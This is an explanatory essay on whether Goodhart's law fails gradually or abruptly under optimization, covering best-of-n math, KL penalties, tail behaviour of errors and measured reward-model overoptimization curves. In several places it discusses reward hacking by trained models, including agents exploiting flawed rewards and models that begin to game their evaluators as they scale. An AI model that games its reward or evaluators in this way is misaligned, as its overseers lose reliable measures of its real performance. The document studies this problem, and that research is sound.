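# Does Goodhart's law set in gradually or suddenly as optimization pressure increases?

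## Proxies, optimization pressure and the meanings of gradual and sudden failure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone starts optimizing it. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Most people now quote a wording that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces to Keith Hoskin in 1996: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

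Suppose the engineers of a video site want people to be better off for having visited. The server logs record watch time but not whether people are better off, so the engineers tune the recommendations to raise watch time. At first this also helps people, because they watch more of what they like. With harder tuning, the system starts to recommend videos that people keep watching but aren't glad they watched. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, cite YouTube as a real case in which overemphasis on watch time harmed user satisfaction.

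The users' well-being is the goal here, or true reward, which the designer wants but can measure only partly or at great cost. Watch time is the proxy, the measure the designer optimizes instead. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap between the two rewards, for any given output, as the true reward minus the proxy reward. A gap does no harm by itself, because a proxy that always read ten points too high would still rank every option correctly.

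Optimizing a proxy can do harm only if the proxy ranks some policies differently from the goal. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions; for a language model it is a probability distribution over outputs.) *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies such that the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the goal. Its example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone outscores cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, so the owner ends up with one clean room when there could have been two. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, but only while the robot chooses from a short list of fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues proved that once policies may randomize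 freely, every proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the goal does. Nearly any proxy can therefore fail, but the theorem doesn't establish how much optimization it takes to reach the failure or how performance on the goal changes along the way.

### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures into four kinds, and most later work on AI uses its names for them.

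In regressional Goodhart, selecting on a noisy measure selects partly for the noise. For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a team that plays less well than one would predict from its height. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches unusual cases in which the proxy relates differently to the goal, as when a wind gauge reads too low in storms too strong for it to measure. In causal Goodhart, raising the proxy does not raise the goal, because the two were correlated without the proxy causing the goal. Carrying an umbrella, for instance, does not bring rain. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with other aims deliberately manipulates the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may be a legend, people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. The basketball and umbrella examples come from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open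 problems about agents that are part of the world they act on.

Manheim and Garrabrant split extremal failure into two types, one gradual and one abrupt. In the first, the proxy is an oversimplified model, such as a straight line fitted to the nearly straight part of a curve, and the error grows gradually as selection moves outward. In the second, a different process operates beyond some boundary. In their simple model of this, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant up to some value *a*, and the proxy plus another constant above *a*.

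### Ways of applying pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for the proxy. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from a model, scores each with the proxy, and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means more pressure.

Researchers measure optimization pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the policy it started from. This is the average, over outputs that the optimized policy produces, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* illustrates the measure with a policy that redraws from the original model until an output lands in some chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the chance that a single draw lands in that set, so ten nats corresponds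 to a set that the original model would hit about once in 22,000 draws.

For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and a single draw can be derived from ranks alone. If u is an output's percentile under the proxy, a single draw has u spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the largest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

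Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Always picking the better one moves the policy log 2 (about 0.7 nats) from its start. Increasing n can't move it further, but the formula's value keeps rising. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outputs have the same score. The error should be small for long texts, because any particular output is so improbable that samples rarely repeat.

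Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model repeatedly produces outputs, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. With language models, the proxy is often a reward model, which is a second model trained on people's comparisons between pairs of outputs. More training steps generally mean more pressure. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically moved the model around 10 nats before performance on the goal began to decline. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to move that far.

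KL distances from the two methods are not directly comparable, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement or damage. A policy can even drift in directions unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without changing its score on either the proxy or the goal.

Developers often put a brake on reinforcement learning by subtracting a penalty from the average proxy score: a coefficient β times the KL divergence. The policy that does best under this penalized objective has an exact form, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out:

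new probability of an output ∝ its starting probability × exp(λ × its proxy score), where λ = 1/β.

The number λ is the inverse temperature. At λ = 0 the policy is unchanged from the starting policy. As λ grows, probability moves toward outputs with high proxy scores, and with no penalty the optimum puts all probability on the top-scoring output, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula applies equally to rewards from human preferences and rewards from automatic checks of correctness, and that the algorithms used in practice only approximate it. The formula is useful for theory because λ can rise continuously, so one can study exactly how the value of the goal changes as λ rises.

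### What "threshold" can mean

Writers who say that Goodhart failure has a threshold may have different curves in mind. A toy case helps to separate them. Suppose that at pressure d the proxy equals 4d and the goal equals 4d − d². At d = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the proxy is 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, while the goal is 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0.

The goal peaks at d = 2. Beyond that point comes overoptimization, the range of pressure in which the proxy still rises while the goal falls. The goal's curve is smooth throughout, with no corner or break at the peak. Its slope decreases at a constant rate from the start, and the gap between proxy and goal, which is d², also widens from the start. A smooth process can therefore have a point beyond which further optimization does harm. Calling that point a threshold is correct in that sense, but misleading if it suggests that the process changes abruptly there.

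The gap between the proxy and the goal can widen even if the goal never peaks. If the goal were 2d, always half the proxy, the gap would grow without limit, but more optimization would still improve the goal. The only problem would be that anyone who took the proxy at face value would expect twice what they got.

A kink is an abrupt change of slope. For example, the goal might rise by 3 for each unit of pressure up to d = 2 and fall by 3 for each unit after that. The curve is continuous, but all measurements before d = 2 lie on one straight line and give no sign of the turn. A jump is an abrupt change in the value itself, as when the goal is 6 just below d = 2 and 0 just above it.

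A steep but continuous curve can be mistaken for a jump if it is measured at too few points. Suppose the KL-regularized policy has access to an exploit, meaning a strategy that scores high on the proxy and low on the goal. The starting policy uses it once in 10,000 outputs, and it scores ten points more on the proxy than ordinary outputs, which all score alike. By the formula above, the odds of the exploit grow by a factor of exp(10λ). An experimenter who tried only λ = 0.4 and λ = 1.5 would see its share go from about half a percent to 99.7 percent and might well report a jump, but measurements in between would trace an ordinary S-shaped curve. How steep that curve looks also depends on whether it is plotted against λ, KL or training steps, since each choice stretches some parts of the axis and compresses others. Stretching the axis continuously can't remove a peak or a jump.

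The average goal may also change without a break as optimization pressure increases, even if the relationship between proxy and goal changes abruptly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's boundary model, the goal can drop as soon as the proxy passes *a*. But under best-of-n, the selected output lies past *a* only some of the time, and more often as n grows. The average goal therefore moves from one regime to the other with no break at any n.

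### The dispute

The argument for sudden failure predates most of the measurements. Demski and Garrabrant write that extremal Goodhart "involves a sharp change in behavior as the system is scaled up", which they think makes it harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart. Under weak optimization, the proxy may show no sign of breaking down. They add that the four kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimization power increases, so success against one is poor evidence of safety from the next. Their argument is conceptual and they measured no curves. A "sharp change" could be a kink, a jump or a steep slope.

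Experiments have found both gradual and sudden failure. Gao and colleagues used a large fixed reward model, the gold reward, as a stand-in for the goal, and fitted smooth curves that rise to a peak and then fall. Pan and colleagues trained agents on flawed rewards in simulated environments and reported phase transitions, meaning capability thresholds at which the agent's behavior changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn in their smooth curves mainly to extremal Goodhart, which Demski and Garrabrant expect to be sharp, so the disagreement is more than a difference of topic.

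Still, the two groups varied optimization differently. Gao and colleagues measured how far policies moved from their starting point, using KL divergence. Pan and colleagues define optimization power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, and they varied it mostly through model size. Because model size comes in separate steps, a drop between two neighboring sizes could be a sudden jump or a steep but continuous decline. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and they warned that adversarial Goodhart might come with phase changes that break the trends they had found.

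Loose vocabulary makes the disagreement look both bigger and vaguer than it is. Skalse and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a curve that rises and then drops off, and call the pattern a "sudden phase transition", which conflates a peak with a jump. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) says that the discrepancy between proxy and true rewards often appears as a "sharp phase transition" in the reward curve. Wang and colleagues report smooth, predictable laws of overoptimization and, a few paragraphs later, assert that a "critical phase transition" occurs as models scale and start to game their evaluators in general. Both pictures may be true of different failures, but the survey gives no test for telling which applies.

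Whether a measure fails gradually or suddenly matters because people mostly cope with bad measures by noticing problems and fixing them, which requires time between the first signs and the damage. A commenter on the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* argued that most things work only because people can see when a metric stops tracking what they care about and then improve it. Pan and colleagues worry that phase transitions come with little warning and that extrapolating visible trends will miss some of them.

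It also needs someone to measure the goal. In a typical overoptimized training run, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, the training reward keeps climbing while separate evaluations peak and decline. In the toy case with the arch, a developer who measures the goal after every unit of pressure sees gains of 3 and 1, then a loss of 1, and can stop there. If the goal collapses suddenly instead, the same developer sees two gains of 3 and then loses everything. In both cases, a developer who watches only the proxy sees a gain of 4 every time.

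## Selecting on a noisy measure: how the tails of the error decide the outcome

The simplest imperfect proxy is the goal plus random error, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart. The harm the error does depends mostly on how often it is very large and whether it is independent of the goal.

### Normal error

Write measure = goal + error. Suppose that the goal and the error are independent and that both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with mean zero. To find the expected goal at a given score, subtract k times the measure from the goal, and choose k so that the remainder is uncorrelated with the measure. The right k is the covariance of goal and measure divided by the variance of the measure, which comes to Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error)). Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score. Therefore

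expected goal at score m = m × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error)).

With a goal variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, the expected goal rises by 1/1.25, or 0.8, for each unit of score. A score of 1 gives an expected goal of 0.8, and a score of 5 gives 4. The shortfall grows from 0.2 to 1 but stays at a fifth of the score, so the expected goal keeps rising. Under best-of-n sampling, the winner of 10 draws has an average score of about 1.7 and an average goal of about 1.4. These averages rise to about 3.6 and 2.9 for 1,000 draws, and to about 4.8 and 3.8 for 60,000. Under the KL-regularized policy, each unit of λ adds 1.25 to the average score and 1 to the average goal.

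In this example, the correlation between measure and goal does fall as selection tightens, from 0.89 across all candidates to 0.64 among the top 10 percent by score and 0.53 among the top 1 percent. The selected candidates have similar scores, so differences in score explain less of how they differ on the goal. Someone who checked only this correlation might conclude that the measure was failing, even though tighter selection would still improve the goal.

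Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, summarize the case of normal distributions as "The proxy is inefficient, but it's not doomed." They argue that this case is a misleading default because normal distributions produce very large errors much more rarely than many real processes do.

### Exponential and power-law error

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its center. A tail is heavy if probability falls off more slowly than any exponential. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) kept the error independent of the goal and varied the error's tail.

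In their easiest case, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, here with an average of 0.1. The expected goal is close to the score minus 0.1 up to a score of 1, then stays at 0.9 however high the score. To score 2, a candidate with a goal of 1 needs an error of 1, while a candidate with a goal of 0 needs an error of 2. The smaller error is about 22,000 times as likely. To score 200, the same two candidates need errors of 199 and 200. The ratio is still 22,000, because each extra unit of exponential error cuts the probability by the same factor, so candidates who score 200 have the same mix of goals as those who score 2.

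The plateau begins once selection has narrowed to the top 10 percent, even though this measure has a correlation of 0.94 with the goal. The expected goal at a given score has a kink at a score of 1, where the slope drops from almost 1 to 0. But selection takes everything above a cutoff, and the average goal of that group levels off smoothly.

With normal error, the good candidate's advantage keeps growing as the score rises. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the smaller error that the good candidate needs is about 400 times as likely as the bad candidate's at a score of 2, and 22,000 times at a score of 3. With power-law error, the advantage shrinks toward nothing as the score rises. If the density of the error falls as x^(−3.5), one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, the smaller error is 11 times as likely at a score of 2, 1.4 times at 10, and 1.04 times at 100. A score of 100 almost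 certainly reflects a huge error, and bad candidates are nearly as likely to have one as good candidates.

As a result, the expected goal declines as the score rises. If the smallest possible error is well below 0.1, the expected goal is 0.94 at a score of 1.1, 0.69 at 2 and 0.53 at 10, approaching the 0.5 that picking at random would give. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that measure and goal can even become negatively correlated among the selected candidates, with a correlation as low as about −1/2. This happens because a worse candidate needs a larger error to be selected, and power-law errors that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by a wide margin.

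The same reasoning works when the goal has no upper limit. Thomas and Kwa ask what is the least improbable way to reach a high total, where the improbability of a value is minus the logarithm of its density. For normal variables, improbability grows as the square of the value. In suitable units, 16 from the error alone has an improbability of 256, while 8 from the goal and 8 from the error have 64 each, or 128 together. High scorers therefore have some of both. If density falls as exp(−√x), 16 from one source has an improbability of 4, and two eights have 5.7 together. High scorers then owe their score almost entirely to the goal or almost entirely to the error, and nearly always to the error if large errors are more probable than equally large values of the goal. Exponential tails are the boundary between these two cases, and there splitting the total makes no difference.

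Thomas and Kwa proved versions of both outcomes. If the error's tail is heavy, reasonably regular, and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the goal's average returns to its value without selection as the cutoff rises. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and the goal is unbounded, the goal's average grows without limit.

When the error is independent of the goal, selection can't push the goal's average below its starting value. For any given error, an option clears the cutoff only if its goal value exceeds some level, and that requirement can only raise the average. One commenter therefore objected to calling the process "catastrophic" when the average ends where it began. The reply was that it is a bad outcome for the developer if alignment training leaves a model no better aligned than before.

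### How tightly one may select

When the error has thick tails and the goal is bounded, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to select at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal across all candidates. At a correlation of 0.9, this means selecting at least the top 48 percent. At 0.99 the minimum is the top 14 percent, and selecting only the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

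These figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, partly because the paper takes the variance of the evenly spread goal to be 1 when it is 1/12. They also don't apply to normal error. With normal variables and a correlation of 0.9, the top 1 percent average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on the goal, while the top 49 percent average only 0.7, so applying the rule there would give up most of the available improvement.

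Even with power-law error, the decline can start early or very late. When the goal is bounded and the error is about 1/256 the size of the goal's variation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the decline starts when selection reaches roughly one candidate in 256. In their example where the goal also has a power-law tail, but a thinner one than the error's, it starts only at about one in four million. If the goal has the thicker tail, the measure becomes more reliable as selection tightens. In their numerical results for the log-normal distribution, the goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, though they warn that the computation may not be reliable.

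### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers use KL penalties partly to limit the damage from errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that such a penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward has a heavy tail.

Suppose the starting policy scores above t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A new policy that produces them once in a hundred outputs raises the average score by at least about 10, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs raises the average by at least as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. By producing even higher scores even more rarely, a policy can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the tail were exponential, with probability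 exp(−t), the two policies above would each have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

If the goal has a light tail, a policy this close to its starting point can't have changed the average goal much either. The proxy can then rise without limit while the goal stays close to where it was, even if the error isn't independent of the goal. Kwa adds in *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* that such a policy almost always behaves like the original model and only rarely picks an output with an extreme score. People who sampled its outputs might therefore see nothing wrong.

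Training won't necessarily find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, which leaves room for the goal to improve. They also proved that if error and goal are independent and light-tailed, and the goal is unbounded, the best policy's average goal value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Remedies for heavy tails include bounding the reward and limiting how much more likely the new policy can make any action.

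Best-of-n is less exposed to extreme errors, since n draws are unlikely to include anything much rarer than one in n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for tails no heavier than exp(−x^θ), for some positive θ, the proxy reward under best-of-n grows at most as a power of log n. Even so, the goal's value can still drift back to its unselected average as n grows.

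### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores on the generated texts were roughly normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed.

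Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for ordinary outputs, and Llama would almost never produce it. A policy that used it one time in a hundred would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 while adding 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama. The heavy-tail theorem requires the opposite, a large gain in reward for a small divergence.

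This is decent evidence that these two models were not vulnerable to the extreme failure, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed. Kwa expects heavier tails where agents act in open-ended environments. Wealth and financial returns have heavy tails, and agents that exploit bugs in physics simulators can produce values thousands of times larger than normal.

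Light-tailed error that is independent of the goal never makes the goal fall, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error was not independent, because outputs with high error may have features that people actively dislike. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open models that were measured.

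### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is the weakest assumption in these models, as several commenters on Thomas and Kwa's post said. One pointed out that the error in an expert's rating of an ordinary research proposal may resemble noise, but a superhumanly manipulative proposal would make the rating useless.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption and distinguishes four outcomes as selection gets harder. With no Goodhart effect, the measure stays informative among top scorers and the goal approaches its maximum. In the benign case, the correlation fades to zero but the goal still approaches its maximum. In the weak case, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong case it approaches its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had used "strong" more loosely, for any case in which further selection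 lowers the goal, so they classify independent power-law error as strong, while the 2025 paper classifies it as weak.

If goal and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the slope of the expected goal against the measure becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, a covariance of 0.2 lowers the slope from 0.8 to 0.73, and a covariance of −0.2 raises it to 0.94. The slope stays positive as long as the goal varies more than the error. If the error varies more, the slope can be negative. With a = 0.25, b = 1 and c = −0.4, it is −1/3, and selection lowers the expected goal from the first step. A designer could detect this before selecting, because the measure and the goal would already be negatively correlated.

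Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example has a worse outcome. The goal follows an exponential distribution, and the error has a power-law tail but tends to be largest where the goal is close to zero. Selecting for high scores therefore favors candidates with a large error and a goal value near zero, so the expected goal falls toward its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. At high cutoffs, a tenfold increase in the cutoff divides the expected goal by 100 if the error's density falls as x^(−3), and by 10,000 if it falls as x^(−5).

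That comparison depends on measuring pressure by the score. In the same example, the chance of clearing the cutoff shrinks by the same factors as the expected goal. If we select the top one in a thousand, the expected goal is about a thousandth with either tail. So a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster per point of score, but not per unit of selection. The goal falls in both cases because large errors go with low goals.

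Dependence can also produce a peak when every distribution involved is normal. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that a reward model gives right answers higher scores on average, but that the scores of wrong answers vary more. With few samples the higher average wins, and accuracy improves. With many samples the larger spread wins, because the highest of n normal scores lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at about

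n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. A small change in spread can therefore determine whether the measure fails after a few samples or only after thousands. Yano and colleagues note that n* marks the crossover, not the exact peak of accuracy. They report that tests on synthetic data and on real reward model scores agreed with the theory.

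Making a measure more accurate in some places can even make selection work less well. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 for candidates whose goal lies between −1 and 1. All other candidates have no error at all. If every candidate had the larger error, the expected goal would rise forever, at a fifth of a point per point of score. Here it levels off, because exceptional candidates no longer get lucky errors and ordinary ones do. (The paper puts the limit at 0. It should be 1, since candidates near 1 need the smallest errors and that advantage keeps growing under a normal tail.)

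El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a more realistic case, a recommender system whose suggestions change what its users say they want. The measure underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure achieved a goal value of 986, while the highest value any version achieved was 56,539.

### Whether anyone can tell in advance

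*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies these theorems to general-purpose AI systems. Nobody can write down the true goal of such a system, so nobody knows the tail of the error. The paper therefore argues that harmful overoptimization is a plausible default, and that nobody can tell in advance how much optimization will cause it. It calls for a limit on optimization.

The theorems show that two measures with the same overall correlation can fail at very different levels of optimization pressure, or not at all, so a good correlation in ordinary use is little reassurance. But not knowing the tail of the error is no reason to assume it is heavy, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed.

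The scores themselves also contain some of the relevant information. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes a method that estimates the tail of the reward scores for each prompt and adapts the selection to it. Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping normal curves to the scores, treat the one with the higher average as the right answers, and stop sampling early if the fit predicts a crossover. Neither method needs answers labelled right or wrong, but both rely on guesses about which part of the scores is error. Yano and colleagues' method would fail if the wrong answers had the higher average.

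### Whether any of these curves jumps

| Assumptions | Average goal as selection tightens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, independent normal error | Rises forever, always short by the same proportion | Benign |
| Bounded goal, independent exponential error | Rises, then stays level | Weak |
| Bounded goal, independent power-law error | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average | Weak |
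| Right and wrong answers with normal scores, wrong ones more variable | Accuracy rises, then falls toward zero | Strong |
| Exponential goal, with the largest errors where the goal is near zero | Falls toward zero at high cutoffs | Strong |

None of these curves has a jump. Whenever scores vary continuously, raising the cutoff slightly removes only a few of the selected candidates, so the average goal of those remaining changes only slightly. Best-of-n is a weighted mixture of such cutoffs, so it behaves the same way. A jump would require a sizable group of candidates with exactly the same score, which would all drop out at once when the cutoff passed them.

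The closest case to an exception is a KL penalty with a heavy-tailed, unbounded reward. When the reward has zero weight, the best policy is the starting policy, but with any positive weight there is no best policy, because the penalized reward can grow without limit. This jump is in the proxy reward, and performance on the true goal doesn't necessarily fall. Real reward models score texts of limited length, so their scores have a maximum, and the proxy reward rises steeply but continuously instead of jumping.

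## Measured curves of reward model overoptimization

In theory, selecting on a flawed measure can make the goal rise forever, level off, or peak and then fall. Finding out which happens with real reward models requires measuring the goal at many levels of optimization pressure. When the goal is human approval, this is expensive because the differences are small, so each point on the curve takes many human judgments. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of the human judges.

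### The 2022 experiment

Their gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. A smaller language model, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote answers to a wide range of instructions. The gold model scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the researchers always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

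They then optimized the language model against each proxy by best-of-n sampling or by PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. They recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout. They set the average gold score of the starting policy to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

Results for a single prompt were erratic. Of 10 answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 by proxy score was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. On any one prompt, the gold score changes abruptly whenever a new answer gets the highest proxy score, so the smooth curves appear only in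 averages over many prompts.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data, and β is not the KL penalty coefficient, which is also usually written β. The earlier toy case, where the goal equals 4d − d², is the best-of-n formula with α = 4 and β = 1.

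The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at distance d* = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper mislabels α/(2β) as the maximum score.) The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd*.

Both peaks are quite flat. When d is r times d*, the gain as a fraction of its peak is 1 − (r − 1)² for best-of-n and r(1 − log r) for reinforcement learning.

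| Distance d, relative to the peak | Gain left, best-of-n | Gain left, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 94% | 97% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 94% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | −195% | 0% |

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2, so that best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5 with a gold score of 1.25. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Increasing d by another 25 percent takes about 47,000 samples and lowers the gold score only to 1.17, the same score as with about 90 samples. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples.

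Reinforcement learning can overoptimize much more easily. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the gold score peaks at step 1,000, it loses about 3 percent of its gain by step 1,250 and all of it by about step 2,700. A developer who measures the goal regularly still has plenty of time to stop.

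Such a developer could even predict the peak before reaching it. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score divided by d is α − βd, which falls in a straight line as d increases. In the example, it is 0.8 at d = 1, which takes about 6 samples, and 0.6 at d = 2, which takes about 150. The line through these points reaches zero at d = 5, and the gold score peaks at half that distance, d = 2.5. If the gold score instead rose steadily up to a kink, measurements taken before the kink would not show where it was.

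The rise in proportion to d has a theoretical explanation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simple model in which the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. They proved that no policy with KL divergence K can improve the average gold reward by more than √(2K) standard deviations, or about 1.41d. So even with a perfect proxy, the gain could be at most proportional to d.

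The decline has no comparable derivation. Gao and colleagues chose their formulas by trying several. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing log d with a power of d also makes the slope finite, but it adds a third parameter, and the best-fitting exponents were so small that the result was nearly the same as the logarithm.

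### How much the smooth fits establish

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. The test was less severe than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d grew only from about 2.4 to 3.2, or 30 percent.

When scores vary continuously, best-of-n can't produce a sudden jump in the gold score, whatever the proxy's flaws, so the absence of a jump is less informative than it looks. The gold score could still have fallen steeply, but it didn't. The smooth curves under reinforcement learning are better evidence that these proxies failed gradually, because nothing guarantees a smooth curve there.

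The fitted coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every proxy and only β shrank as the proxy grew, so the peak could be predicted for different proxy sizes. The peak's location depends exponentially on α/β, so small changes in β move it a lot. If α/β is 3, the peak comes at about 55 nats, and lowering β by 10 percent moves it to about 106 nats. More preference data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though with a less regular trend.

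Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty just made the policy stop moving sooner. By contrast, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance. The two may describe different setups, since Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. If Gao and colleagues are right, a penalty can keep a policy from going past the gold score's peak but can't raise that peak, and the developer still has to find where it occurs.

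### What the coefficients mean

Gao and colleagues suggest that α and β reflect different kinds of Goodhart failure. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, with a slope greater than α, and they attribute the difference to regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization pushes the policy toward answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

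Independent normal noise fits this account. In the earlier example with normal error, best-of-n raises the proxy by about 1.5 and the goal by about 1.2 per unit of d. The goal never falls, so β would be close to zero. Something other than normal noise must have caused the decline in the experiment.

But a positive β can have causes other than extremal Goodhart. The goal can also rise and then fall when independent error has a power-law tail, or when the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right answers. A curve fitted to either case would have a positive β. α doesn't isolate regressional Goodhart either, since Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much the same in their data.

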